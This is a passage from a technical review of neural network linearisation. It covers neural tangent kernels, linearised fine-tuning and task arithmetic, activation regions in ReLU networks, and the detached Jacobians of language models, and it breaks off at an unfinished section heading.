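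St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product between the hidden vectors of two inputs changes during training. They propose using such inner products to define features in the lazy regime. However, they keep the last hidden layer at a finite width while the others become infinitely wide. If the last layer's width N grows too, its hidden vector has a length of about √N, so a change of length 1 becomes negligible by comparison.

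Their experiment is not strong evidence about the limit either. They trained ReLU networks on part of a text dataset and found that the last hidden layer moved a distance of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000. The typical change per unit, found by dividing by the square root of the width, rose from 0.049 to 0.061. In the lazy limit, tripling the width should have reduced it by a factor of 1.7. The largest change in any single unit also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, so these networks were not yet behaving as the limit describes.

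The argument works better against one well-known demonstration. Yang and Hu found that word vectors from an infinitely wide lazy network were useless for completing analogies, but vectors from a network with μP scaling did much better. St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that the lazy network had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function, and that each word had its own input. The hidden vectors of different words were therefore random and unrelated, and stayed that way. With ReLU and a second hidden layer, the vectors of different words are correlated from the start, so the demonstration does not show that every lazy network has useless features.

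A lazy network's predictions do not depend on how one defines features. The trained function is still the result of kernel regression, and the architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine the kernel before training. St-Arnaud and colleagues themselves use this fixed kernel to calculate the network's output.

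## Do networks used in practice train like their linear approximation?

Researchers can train a network and its linearised version from the same weights on the same data, then measure how much they differ afterwards. Most of these comparisons use small image datasets. The results depend heavily on the task, the amount of data and the point in training at which the network is linearised.

### Image classifiers and their kernels

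Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute the exact neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. This let them run kernel regression on all of CIFAR-10 and compare it with ordinary networks of the same design, with 1,024 channels per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks without data augmentation, batch normalisation or other common aids. Some networks used pooling, meaning they averaged over all image positions before the final layer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

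| Layers | Network, no pooling | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel was about 6 points behind the best network. Kernels did better than the shallowest networks but gained little from extra layers, while the networks without pooling kept improving up to 21 layers. The kernels' lead over the shallowest networks may be partly due to problems training those networks, since the three-layer network without pooling never fitted all its training data.

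Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits. But an infinitely wide network can also learn features if its output is scaled differently, so the gap between finite networks and the infinite-width kernel probably has more to do with the kernel being fixed than with width. Linearising a network of practical size can do worse than using the exact kernel. Arora and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by 5% even on the easy task of telling aeroplanes from cars.

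### Linearising later in training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) investigated when the gap arises. They trained a 20-layer ResNet normally for some number of epochs (passes through the data), linearised it around its weights at that point, and then trained only the linearised version. After three or four epochs of normal training, the linearised network's error was at most a third of what it was when they linearised at the start. After 30 to 90 epochs, it matched a network trained normally for all 200. The comparison favours the linearised network, because its score was taken when its test error was lowest.

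The kernel changed fastest early in training and then kept changing at a slow, steady rate. The first few epochs also largely determined where training would end. Fort and colleagues made copies of a partly trained network and trained each on the data in a different order. If they made the copies after two or three epochs, the error stayed low along a straight line in weight space between the final networks. If they made the copies earlier, the line passed through a region of high error.

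Kernel theory assumes very small training steps, so the large learning rates used in practice might have caused the gap. To check, Fort and colleagues continued normal training at a very low learning rate. The network still beat its linearised version if they lowered the rate during the first few epochs, but not if they did so later. The network's nonlinear dependence on its weights therefore matters early on, even with small steps. The gap that remains until epoch 30 to 90 seems to come from large steps.

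A kernel that performs as well as a network on one dataset may not do so as the dataset grows. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that kernels improved more slowly than networks with more training data, even when the kernels came from partly trained networks. Theories of linearised networks can reproduce the general form of scaling laws, but these kernels did not match the networks' rate of improvement.

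### Why learning a direction saves data

For some tasks, every fixed kernel provably needs far more data than a method that learns features. Suppose the inputs x have 100 dimensions and are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 10. The target y depends only on u · x, the input's position along one unknown direction u. The target is the sum of a linear part and a cubic part, which are uncorrelated and each contribute half the variance.

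Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of n functions K(x, xᵢ), one for each training example. The training inputs determine these functions and the labels affect only the weights, so the prediction lies in a space of at most n dimensions that does not depend on u. The cubic parts for all possible directions u span a space of 171,600 dimensions, and for a random u the cubic part's variance is, on average, spread evenly across them. The n functions can therefore capture at most n/171,600 of that variance, averaged over u. With 10,000 examples this is less than 6%, so any fixed kernel leaves at least 47% of the target's total variance unexplained on average.

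A method that learns the direction only has to estimate the 100 entries of u. Because of the straight-line part, the average of yx over the examples points along u, apart from sampling noise. With 10,000 examples, the cosine of the angle between this average and u is about 0.99, and fitting a one-variable curve along the estimated direction leaves only about 4% of the variance unexplained. A two-layer ReLU network can learn the direction in a similar way. If its output starts at zero, the first gradient step moves each hidden unit's incoming weights roughly along u or in the opposite direction.

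This depends on the linear part of the target. If the target were purely cubic, the average of yx would be zero apart from noise, and the first gradient step would contain almost no information about u. The bound also applies only to kernels chosen without using the labels. It does not limit the kernels that Fort and colleagues took from partly trained networks, because training had already adapted those kernels to the labels.

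### Tasks on which the linear model wins

The usual image labels may happen to suit neural networks, so Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced their labels. They computed the eigenfunctions of a network's kernel at initialisation. Each eigenfunction assigns a number to every image, and they labelled the images by the sign of one eigenfunction at a time. Eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues are easier for the kernel to learn.

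They trained several networks, from small ones to an 18-layer ResNet, and their linearised versions on these labels. As the eigenvalue fell, both became less accurate on new images. The ResNet also took longer to fit the harder labels, and its weights moved further. The starting kernel therefore ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, but it did not predict how well the networks would do, because the linearised models were much more accurate than the networks.

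Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measure difficulty by alignment, the average of f(x) K(x, x′) f(x′) over pairs of inputs, where f is the target. Alignment is high if inputs with the same label tend to have similar gradients. For an eigenfunction, it equals the eigenvalue. They tested this measure on tasks where the label depends on which side of a plane the input lies. Convolutional networks did better on tasks with higher alignment, so alignment again ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, but this time the networks clearly outperformed their linearised versions.

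The experiments also included a more ordinary task, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Some networks did much better than their linearised versions, mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, a network can fit the data without moving far from its starting weights, so the linear approximation stays more accurate.

### How the kernel turns towards the labels

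Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict the 500th eigenfunction of its starting kernel. During training, the kernel's alignment with this eigenfunction grew much more than its alignment with the others they tracked. They describe this as the kernel rotating mostly along a single axis.

A small linear network shows how this can happen. Take f(x) = a(w · x), where a is a number and w is a vector. Its kernel is

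K(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′).

The first term contributes equally in every input direction, and the second contributes only along w. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the kernel's eigenvalue is a² + |w|² along w and a² along every perpendicular direction. Suppose the target is u · x for a direction u of length 1, and training starts from small, balanced weights. Training ends with a = 1 and w = u, so the eigenvalues, which all start near 0, grow to 2 along the target direction and 1 along the others.

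This rotation speeds up training but does not always improve accuracy on new data. For the 400th eigenfunction, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared a ResNet with two linear models, which used the kernels from the start and end of the ResNet's training. The model with the final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the one with the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower and close to the ResNet's. Just a few epochs of normal training before linearising made the linear model considerably worse on this task, but much better in Fort and colleagues' experiment. The kernel adapts to the training labels in both cases, and whether this helps on new images depends on the task.

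The order in which a kernel learns may also help explain shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse this for linear networks and clustered data.

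Suppose two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data, their centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, and each has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. The kernel's eigenvalues along the two centres are then 1.05 and 0.15, so a linear network with this kernel learns the direction of the larger cluster seven times as fast. After training, the network's weights along the two directions are still unequal, at about 0.90 and 0.33 in size. Both would be 1 if the clusters had no internal variance. Lim and colleagues found that, in a convolutional ReLU network trained on Waterbirds, the features with the largest eigenvalues focused on the background.

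### Fine-tuning near the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning should suit linearisation better than training from scratch, because a pretrained model often needs only small changes. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, describe how Malladi and colleagues (2023) extended the infinite-width theory to pretrained language models. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning can behave like kernel regression under certain conditions, and found that a meaningful prompt was critical. A prompt might turn sentiment classification into predicting the word "good" or "bad". A good prompt should reduce the starting error, which is consistent with Chizat and colleagues' condition for lazy training. But Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning does not always behave like kernel regression.

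Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|² to the training loss, which pulls the weights θ back towards their pretrained values θ₀. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- E is the size of the model's starting error on the training set.
- L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights.
- S limits how fast the gradients can change with the weights.

The limits L and S need to hold only within a distance r of the pretrained weights. If λ is at least 2EL/r, the weights never leave this region. After training for time t, the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models then differ by at most

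2L²E (1 + 4SE/λ) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

If λ is smaller, the theorem guarantees this only for a limited time.

The paper's title claims more than the theorem proves. The theorem assumes a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights, a squared loss and very small gradient steps. Language models are usually fine-tuned with a different loss and optimiser, and often without this pull, so the theorem doesn't show that linearisation explains ordinary fine-tuning.

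The bound also grows with training time and can quickly become useless. If E, L, S and r all equal 1, the smallest allowed λ is 2, and the bound at t = 1 is 3.4. But the two outputs can never differ by more than 2, because each model's error starts at 1 and never rises above 1.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using a more typical loss and optimiser. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained matrices unchanged and trains a low-rank correction to each. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, raising the penalty strength λ from 0 to 10 made the weights move 64% less, but reduced the gap between the outputs of the model and its linearised version by only 24%. Accuracy hardly changed. On SST-2, a sentiment task, a weak penalty of λ = 0.1 kept the weights closer to their starting point but widened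 the output gap from 2.79 to 3.40. The penalty narrowed the gap only when λ was 5 or more. Staying closer to the pretrained weights therefore does not always make a model behave more like its linearised version.

They also tried to predict fine-tuning results from the starting kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The condition number distinguished fairly well between easier and harder tasks, but they compared only four. It was much less useful for choosing which weights to train within a task. On Yelp reviews, different choices gave condition numbers from 39 to 4,167, yet accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The largest eigenvalue worked better, identifying the choice of layers with the lowest training loss on both CoLA and SST-2.

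### Adding and subtracting tasks

A linearised network can also be useful as a model in its own right, for example in task arithmetic, which combines separately fine-tuned models. Subtracting the pretrained weights from a model's fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, and adding several task vectors to the pretrained weights gives one model for all the tasks. Ortiz-Jiménez and others showed in 2023 that this works better with linearised networks, according to *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026).

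If J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀, adding two task vectors to a linearised network gives

f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ₁ + J(x)τ₂.

In the linearised network, each task vector changes the output by the same amount whether or not the other is present. In the original network, the second-order term of the Taylor series also contains products of τ₁ and τ₂, which did not arise when either model was fine-tuned on its own. Eight task vectors form 28 such pairs.

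Porrello and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight image-classification datasets, using the image model CLIP. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the smallest version of CLIP they tested. The pretrained model scored 48.4%, and models fine-tuned separately for each task averaged 90.9%.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Add the task vectors directly | 32.0 | 76.7 |
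| Multiply them by a tuned factor first | 73.5 | 78.8 |

Adding ordinary task vectors without tuning their size made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Tuning their size removed most of the difference between ordinary and linearised fine-tuning. In a test with the text model T5, where the vectors' size was also tuned, linearisation raised accuracy only from 75.7% to 76.9%.

Subtracting a task vector is meant to remove an ability. This lowered accuracy on the unwanted task from 48.4% to 20.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 9.3% with linearised fine-tuning. In both cases, accuracy on the general image dataset ImageNet fell from 63.3% to 60.5%.

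Tasks can still interfere with each other in a linearised network, because adding τ₂ changes the output on a first-task input x by J(x)τ₂. Porrello and colleagues reduce this interference by penalising the average squared size of the change while training τ₂. This average equals τ₂ᵀGτ₂, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the first task's inputs. One can therefore compute G once and share it without sharing the task's data. The full matrix is far too large, so they approximate it layer by layer with smaller matrices. The penalty raised accuracy from 76.7% to 85.8% when they added the vectors directly.

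These results are evidence that linearised networks are easier to combine, but not that ordinary fine-tuning is linear. Direct addition fails, which suggests that the original network is far from linear over the distance covered by all eight task vectors together, even if the linear approximation is reasonable over each vector alone.

### Using the kernel of a trained network

The kernel of a finished network can be informative even if it changed throughout training. For example, it can help bound how much worse a model will do on new labels than on its training labels. For linear models with a weight penalty λ, such bounds often use an effective dimension,

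Σ (μ / (μ + λ))²,

where the μ are the eigenvalues of the average outer product of the model's gradients with themselves. This roughly counts the patterns that the model can fit freely. A pattern whose eigenvalue is ten times λ counts as 0.83, while one whose eigenvalue is a tenth of λ counts as only 0.008.

In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to nonlinear networks by using the gradients at the trained weights. They add a curvature correction, which is small if the training errors are small and zero if the model is linear in its weights. Their bound applies to new noisy labels for the same inputs, not to new inputs. Computing it requires the trained weights, so it can't be used to predict before training which features a network will learn.

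Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses the trained kernel to look for features in networks outside the lazy regime. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns a number to every input in a dataset, so one can check whether the numbers vary with a recognisable property of the inputs.

One of Lin's tests used a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 29. Earlier research had shown that such networks solve the task with sines and cosines. The trained kernel had two distinct groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The eigenvectors in the first group closely matched sines and cosines of the two separate inputs, and those in the second matched sines and cosines of their sum and difference. The first match was present before training, because it follows from how the inputs are encoded. The second developed during training and grew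 fastest around the time the network began to generalise, so it is better evidence that the kernel can reveal learned features.

Lin also studied Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple stories. The test covered 14 grammatical features of the model's predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. For each feature, Lin chose the best-matching kernel direction on half of the passages and scored it on the other half. The kernel directions beat principal components, the directions along which the model's activations vary most, on 13 of the 14 features. For nouns, the kernel directions scored 0.994 and the principal components 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

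Principal components are a fairly weak comparison, since they ignore how activations affect the output. Lin chose them partly because the dataset was too small to train a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding features. Lin also notes that the results are correlational. Lin did not run a test like Belrose and Rigg's erasure experiment to show whether interventions based on the kernel directions would change the model's behaviour.

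## Can a network's output on one input be written as a single matrix product?

Linearising a network in its weights helps explain training. To explain what a trained network does with one input, researchers instead hold the weights fixed and look for a matrix that maps that input to the network's output. In a ReLU network, the architecture provides such a matrix.

### One matrix per region

For a given input, each ReLU multiplies its value by 1 or 0. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices that hold these ones and zeros for the first and second hidden layers. A network with two hidden layers then computes

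f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Ax + c,

where

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

A and c depend on the input only through which units are on, so all inputs with the same on/off pattern share them. A is also the Jacobian at each of these inputs.

For example, three ReLU units can compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

At the input (3, 1), the first two units are on, and A is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). At (1, 3), only the second unit is on, and A is (0, 1). Each matrix gives the correct output, 3, at its own input and the wrong output, 1, at the other.

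A unit switches on or off where its value before the ReLU crosses zero. While the earlier units keep their states, this value is an affine function of the input, so each state corresponds to a linear inequality on the input. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern of on and off units form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that may be unbounded.

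These activation regions can be smaller than the linear regions, on which the function stays affine. The network for max(x₁, x₂) has four activation regions but only two linear regions, because crossing the line x₂ = 0 switches two units without changing the affine formula for the output. For typical weights, most activation regions have different matrices, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are similar.

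Neighbouring regions usually differ in the state of a single unit. Their matrices then differ by a matrix of rank one, built from the weights leading into and out of that unit. One can also calculate how far an input can move in any direction while its matrix stays correct. The point (3, 1) is 1.41 away from the line x₁ = x₂, so the matrix (1, 0) remains correct for any change to the input shorter than that.

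### Counting the regions

A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) showed how much depth can increase the number of regions. A network with two inputs and 40 ReLU units in one hidden layer has at most 821 regions. The paper's construction arranges the same units in four layers of ten and reaches at least 875,000. Each layer folds its input space so that many separate areas overlap, and any boundary a later layer draws there appears in all of them.

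The construction needs carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small enough changes to the weights leave the regions in place, but they may have to be very small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network that computes a sawtooth function, and most of its regions disappeared.

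They also proved that, in randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. A unit can add many regions only if its value before the ReLU crosses zero many times along the line, which is unlikely with random weights. In networks they trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered.

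In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the same researchers bounded the average number of regions per unit volume by

(T × number of units)ⁿ / n!,

where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant that depends on the weights' distribution but not directly on depth. Two-dimensional slices through their MNIST networks contained about N²/2 regions, and the number changed little during training. For 40 units this rule gives 800, close to the maximum for one layer and about a thousandth of what Montúfar and colleagues' construction achieves. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of the experiments even suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

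The number of regions can still be very large. If a network has more inputs than units, the bound for N units is 2ᴺ again. A single layer of 192 units with 784 pixel inputs typically reaches this bound, with about 6 × 10⁵⁷ regions. The regions are also small. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, which is at most 0.008 for 192 units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than 1% of the change from turning one black pixel white.

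Two images therefore seldom share a region. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, tested several kinds of trained image classifier and found that almost every region contained at most one training example. Near real images, each region's matrix thus applies in practice to only one image. Very narrow networks were an exception, as were inputs unlike the training data. When the researchers fed random points to small networks trained on MNIST, the number of occupied regions was less than a fifth of the number of points.

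### The polytope lens

Interpretability researchers often describe a network's internal activations in terms of directions, such as a direction for "dog" or "wheel". In a linear network, lengthening an activation vector would strengthen its effect without changing what it represents. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) showed that this can fail in an image classifier. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, because the longer vector had switched units in later layers on or off.

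One proposal is to use groups of neighbouring regions as the basic units of description. Each region is identified by a list of which units are on in the layers that follow. Regions with similar lists should apply similar matrices, because switching one unit on or off makes only a rank-one change to the matrix, and that change should be small unless the unit's weights are unusually large. One can therefore group regions by clustering their lists, without examining every region. In the language model GPT-2 small, this produced clusters with recognisable meanings. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained various terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

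Black and colleagues also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They found a small but statistically significant difference, which grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. They expected that, as an activation vector was scaled up, the classification would change where the vector crossed many boundaries. But most boundaries lay between zero and the original vector, and the classification often changed at much greater lengths, where there were few boundaries.

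One of their results supports the simpler view. Using a standard factorisation method, they found directions in GPT-2 small and in the image classifier that mostly had a single meaning, even though each passes through many regions. If such directions are common, describing individual regions may add little.

The drawback of the polytope lens is that each direction has a guaranteed meaning only within its region. Black and colleagues write that they are "not sure" whether the benefits justify this. They also leave open how to extend the idea to transformers, where smooth activation functions blur the boundaries between regions and attention multiplies functions of different tokens.

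### The constant term

Even within one region, the matrix A can be a poor guide to the output, because the constant c also contributes. *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) computed A and c for each test image and classified the image using Ax alone or c alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Whole network | Ax alone | c alone |
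|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 92.2 | 18.2 | 87.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.7 | 5.6 | 58.9 |

In the larger networks, c carries most of the information about the class. It is constant only within a region and varies across images with the pattern of active units, which evidently contains a lot of information about what is in the picture. He et al. found the same with a nearest-neighbour classifier that recognised MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy using only the on/off patterns.

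A heat map of how each pixel contributes to Ax can therefore be exact and still miss most of what determines the prediction. The split between Ax and c also depends on which image counts as zero. If we subtract the average image m from every input before the first layer and adjust that layer's biases to compensate, the outputs stay the same, but Am moves from the matrix part into the constant. Li and colleagues trace most of c to the constants that batch normalisation adds at each layer, and suggest training networks without batch normalisation.

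### Denoisers without biases

*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) gives a cleaner example, from networks that remove random noise from photographs. The constant c was small at the noise levels used in training, but at higher levels it grew very rapidly and the denoising got much worse. This suggested that the network's additive constants were causing the failure, so Mohan and colleagues removed them all and retrained it. When they trained both versions on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 255), only the version without constants still worked well at 90.

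Without constants, the output for a noisy image y is exactly A_y y, where the matrix A_y depends on the image. Each row of A_y lists the weights the network uses to average the noisy pixels into an estimate of one clean pixel. Mohan and colleagues found that these averages cover uniform areas but stop at edges, and that they spread over more pixels as the noise increases. Engineers had earlier designed filters by hand to do the same.

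They also computed the singular values of A_y for ten images of 40 × 40 pixels. Most were close to zero, so the network keeps only a few of the 1,600 directions. These directions resemble features of the clean image, and their effective number falls roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level. The matrices thus show that the network's general strategy is to keep the directions in which the image stands out from the noise. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the same approach to a more recent architecture.

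A ReLU network without constants satisfies f(αy) = αf(y) for any α ≥ 0, because multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't turn any unit on or off. Such a network need not be linear, although Mohan and colleagues call it "strictly linear". For example, the network for max(x₁, x₂) has no constants, and its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to 2, but its output for their sum, (1, 1), is 1.

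The scaling rule is still enough for the ordinary Jacobian to reproduce the output. Differentiating both sides of the rule with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives J(y)y = f(y). This holds for any differentiable function that obeys the rule, with or without ReLUs. Transformers do not obey it, so their ordinary Jacobians do not reproduce their outputs.

### Freezing a language model

Golden's detached Jacobian reproduces a transformer's output because it freezes the nonlinear factors. The published version of that work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), writes each nonlinear step as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input, and then freezes A(x). The method requires layers without bias terms, as in many openly available language models.

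In RMSNorm, the frozen factor is the denominator. If x = (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54, and the frozen version divides every vector by 3.54. Multiplying x by the frozen matrix gives the whole normalised vector, whereas multiplying it by the ordinary Jacobian of RMSNorm gives almost zero, because lengthening x hardly changes the normalised vector.

In Swish and the similar activation function GELU, Golden freezes the gate. Llama 3 uses a variant, SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of the input entry by entry:

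SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊙ (Zx).

Here Golden freezes all of Swish(Wx) and lets Zx vary. In attention, Golden freezes the softmax weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done in small transformers without feed-forward layers.

After these steps, the model's final vector y, from which it computes the scores for the next token, is a sum over the tokens of the text:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k.

Each Jᵢ multiplies only the starting vector of token i, but its entries depend on the whole text through the frozen factors. In Llama 3.2 3B, each starting vector has 3,072 entries, so each matrix has about 9.4 million. Computing the matrices for a text of eight tokens takes about ten seconds.

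Golden compared the sum with the output for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In double precision, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. An earlier version of the work reported about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. Rounding alone would produce errors that shrink this way as precision increases. The equality follows from algebra, and the experiment confirms that the software implements it correctly.

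### Low rank and decoded tokens

Golden measured the effective rank of these matrices by their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It ranges from 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, to 3,072, when all 3,072 are equal. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At 1.01, the squares of the other singular values add up to 1% of the square of the largest. For later tokens, the stable rank was higher in Qwen than in Llama.

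Singular vectors can also be turned into words. Golden compared the input directions with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary, and converted the output directions into token scores the way the model converts its final vector. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions gave "most" and "first", and the input directions gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some words with no clear connection to the text.

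The same procedure works on the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which continues the sentence with "only", the decoded words from early layers were unintelligible. Words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" appeared from about layer 25, and "only" became prominent later.

Golden also used the decoded words to compare models. For the phrase "The broken", Qwen's second output direction gave Chinese words for a bicycle, a vase, a necklace and a window. Golden writes that related non-English words appear "in nearly every example", but counted them in 38 of the 100 phrases. These classifications depend on a reader's judgement of which words are related, so they are better used as leads for further study.

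### Why reconstruction is not prediction

For any output y and any nonzero input x, the matrix

M = yxᵀ / |x|²

satisfies Mx = y, because xᵀx = |x|². It would do so even if y came from a random number generator. With k tokens, we can give token i the matrix yxᵢᵀ / (k|xᵢ|²), and the k products again add up to y exactly. An error of 10⁻¹³ therefore cannot show that a matrix describes how a model works. What it tells us about the model depends on how someone chose the matrix.

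Some of the other findings are also weaker evidence than they seem. The trivial matrix has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its only output direction is y, which decodes to the predicted token, and its input direction is xᵢ, which decodes to the token in the text. Finding the prediction and the input words among the leading singular vectors therefore doesn't distinguish the detached Jacobian from a matrix with no information about the model's workings. The later singular vectors, the differences between tokens and the changes from layer to layer are more informative, because the trivial matrix does not account for them.

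The detached Jacobian comes from the model's weights, but it also depends on which terms are frozen. Take a single SwiGLU unit with two inputs, Swish(x₁)x₂, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Its output is 1.762 × 3 = 5.285. Freezing Swish(x₁), as Golden does, gives the matrix (0, 1.762), so the whole output comes from the second input. Freezing x₂ and the gate inside Swish instead gives (2.642, 0), so the whole output comes from the first input. Both matrices reproduce 5.285 exactly. The true gradient is (3.272, 1.762), so the output responds to both inputs.

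Even with a single input, a frozen slope can have the wrong sign or be too small, as it was for Swish at an input of 1. The table shows how Swish's output changes when its input rises by 0.1.

| Input | Output | Frozen slope | True slope | Change predicted by frozen slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 | +0.088 | +0.109 |
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 | +0.012 | −0.009 |

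At an input of 2, the frozen slope underestimates the change by about a fifth. At −2, it has the wrong sign, because raising the input brings it closer to zero but also opens the gate, which has the stronger effect on the output.

The ordinary Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, which the frozen one does not, but Golden shows that multiplying it by the input gives a vector far from the model's output. Golden takes this as evidence that freezing is necessary. Freezing is necessary for writing the output as a matrix product with no constant, but the usual estimate of the output after a change δ, f(x) + Jδ, doesn't need it because its constant is already the correct output at x. This does not establish how large δ can be before the estimate becomes inaccurate.

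The detached Jacobian is valid only at its own input, so Golden describes transformers as "pointwise" linear, in contrast to piecewise linear ReLU networks. Golden adds that this limit matters less for language models, because their inputs are always tokens, whose vectors are isolated points. But many questions about a model involve replacing one token with another, for example "bridge" with "tunnel". The new word would change the gates, normalisation factors and attention weights, so the matrices from the original sentence could not reliably predict the result.

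### Uses of the frozen matrix

The frozen matrices give an exact account of one output. The tokens' contributions add up with nothing left over, and so do the contributions within a layer. This account can suggest which words or components to examine, though a different way of freezing could divide the output differently. In the denoisers, the account was more informative because A_y was also the true Jacobian and its filters varied sensibly with the image and the noise.

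Golden also tried using the matrices to change a model's behaviour. Golden took the matrix from an intermediate layer as the model read "The Golden Gate", multiplied a new text's token vectors by it, and mixed the result into the activations at the same layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B, asked to continue a sentence about visiting Arizona, placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon.

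Golden regards this as validation that the matrix captures real semantic content. It is a better test than reconstruction because it applies the matrix to inputs other than its own. However, the paper reports only one example for each of three models. There is also a simpler explanation. If one singular value dominates the matrix, multiplying almost any vector by it gives a result along the same output direction. The method would then amount to adding a fixed "Golden Gate" vector, which is already a standard way to steer a model. Comparing the two methods would show whether the rest of the matrix matters.

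Researchers can also test a linear model on its predictions from the start. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026), a 32-dimensional linear model closely matched how GPT-2-large's final output shifted when vectors were added at each layer.

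## What can be read from a transformer's weights when attention is held fixed?

Unlike Golden's frozen matrices, which change with every text, a model's weight matrices stay the same. If attention is a transformer's only nonlinear step, freezing the attention weights leaves products of weight matrices that can be computed without running the model. Elhage and colleagues derived these products for small models without feed-forward layers, ignoring normalisation.

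### Two matrices per head

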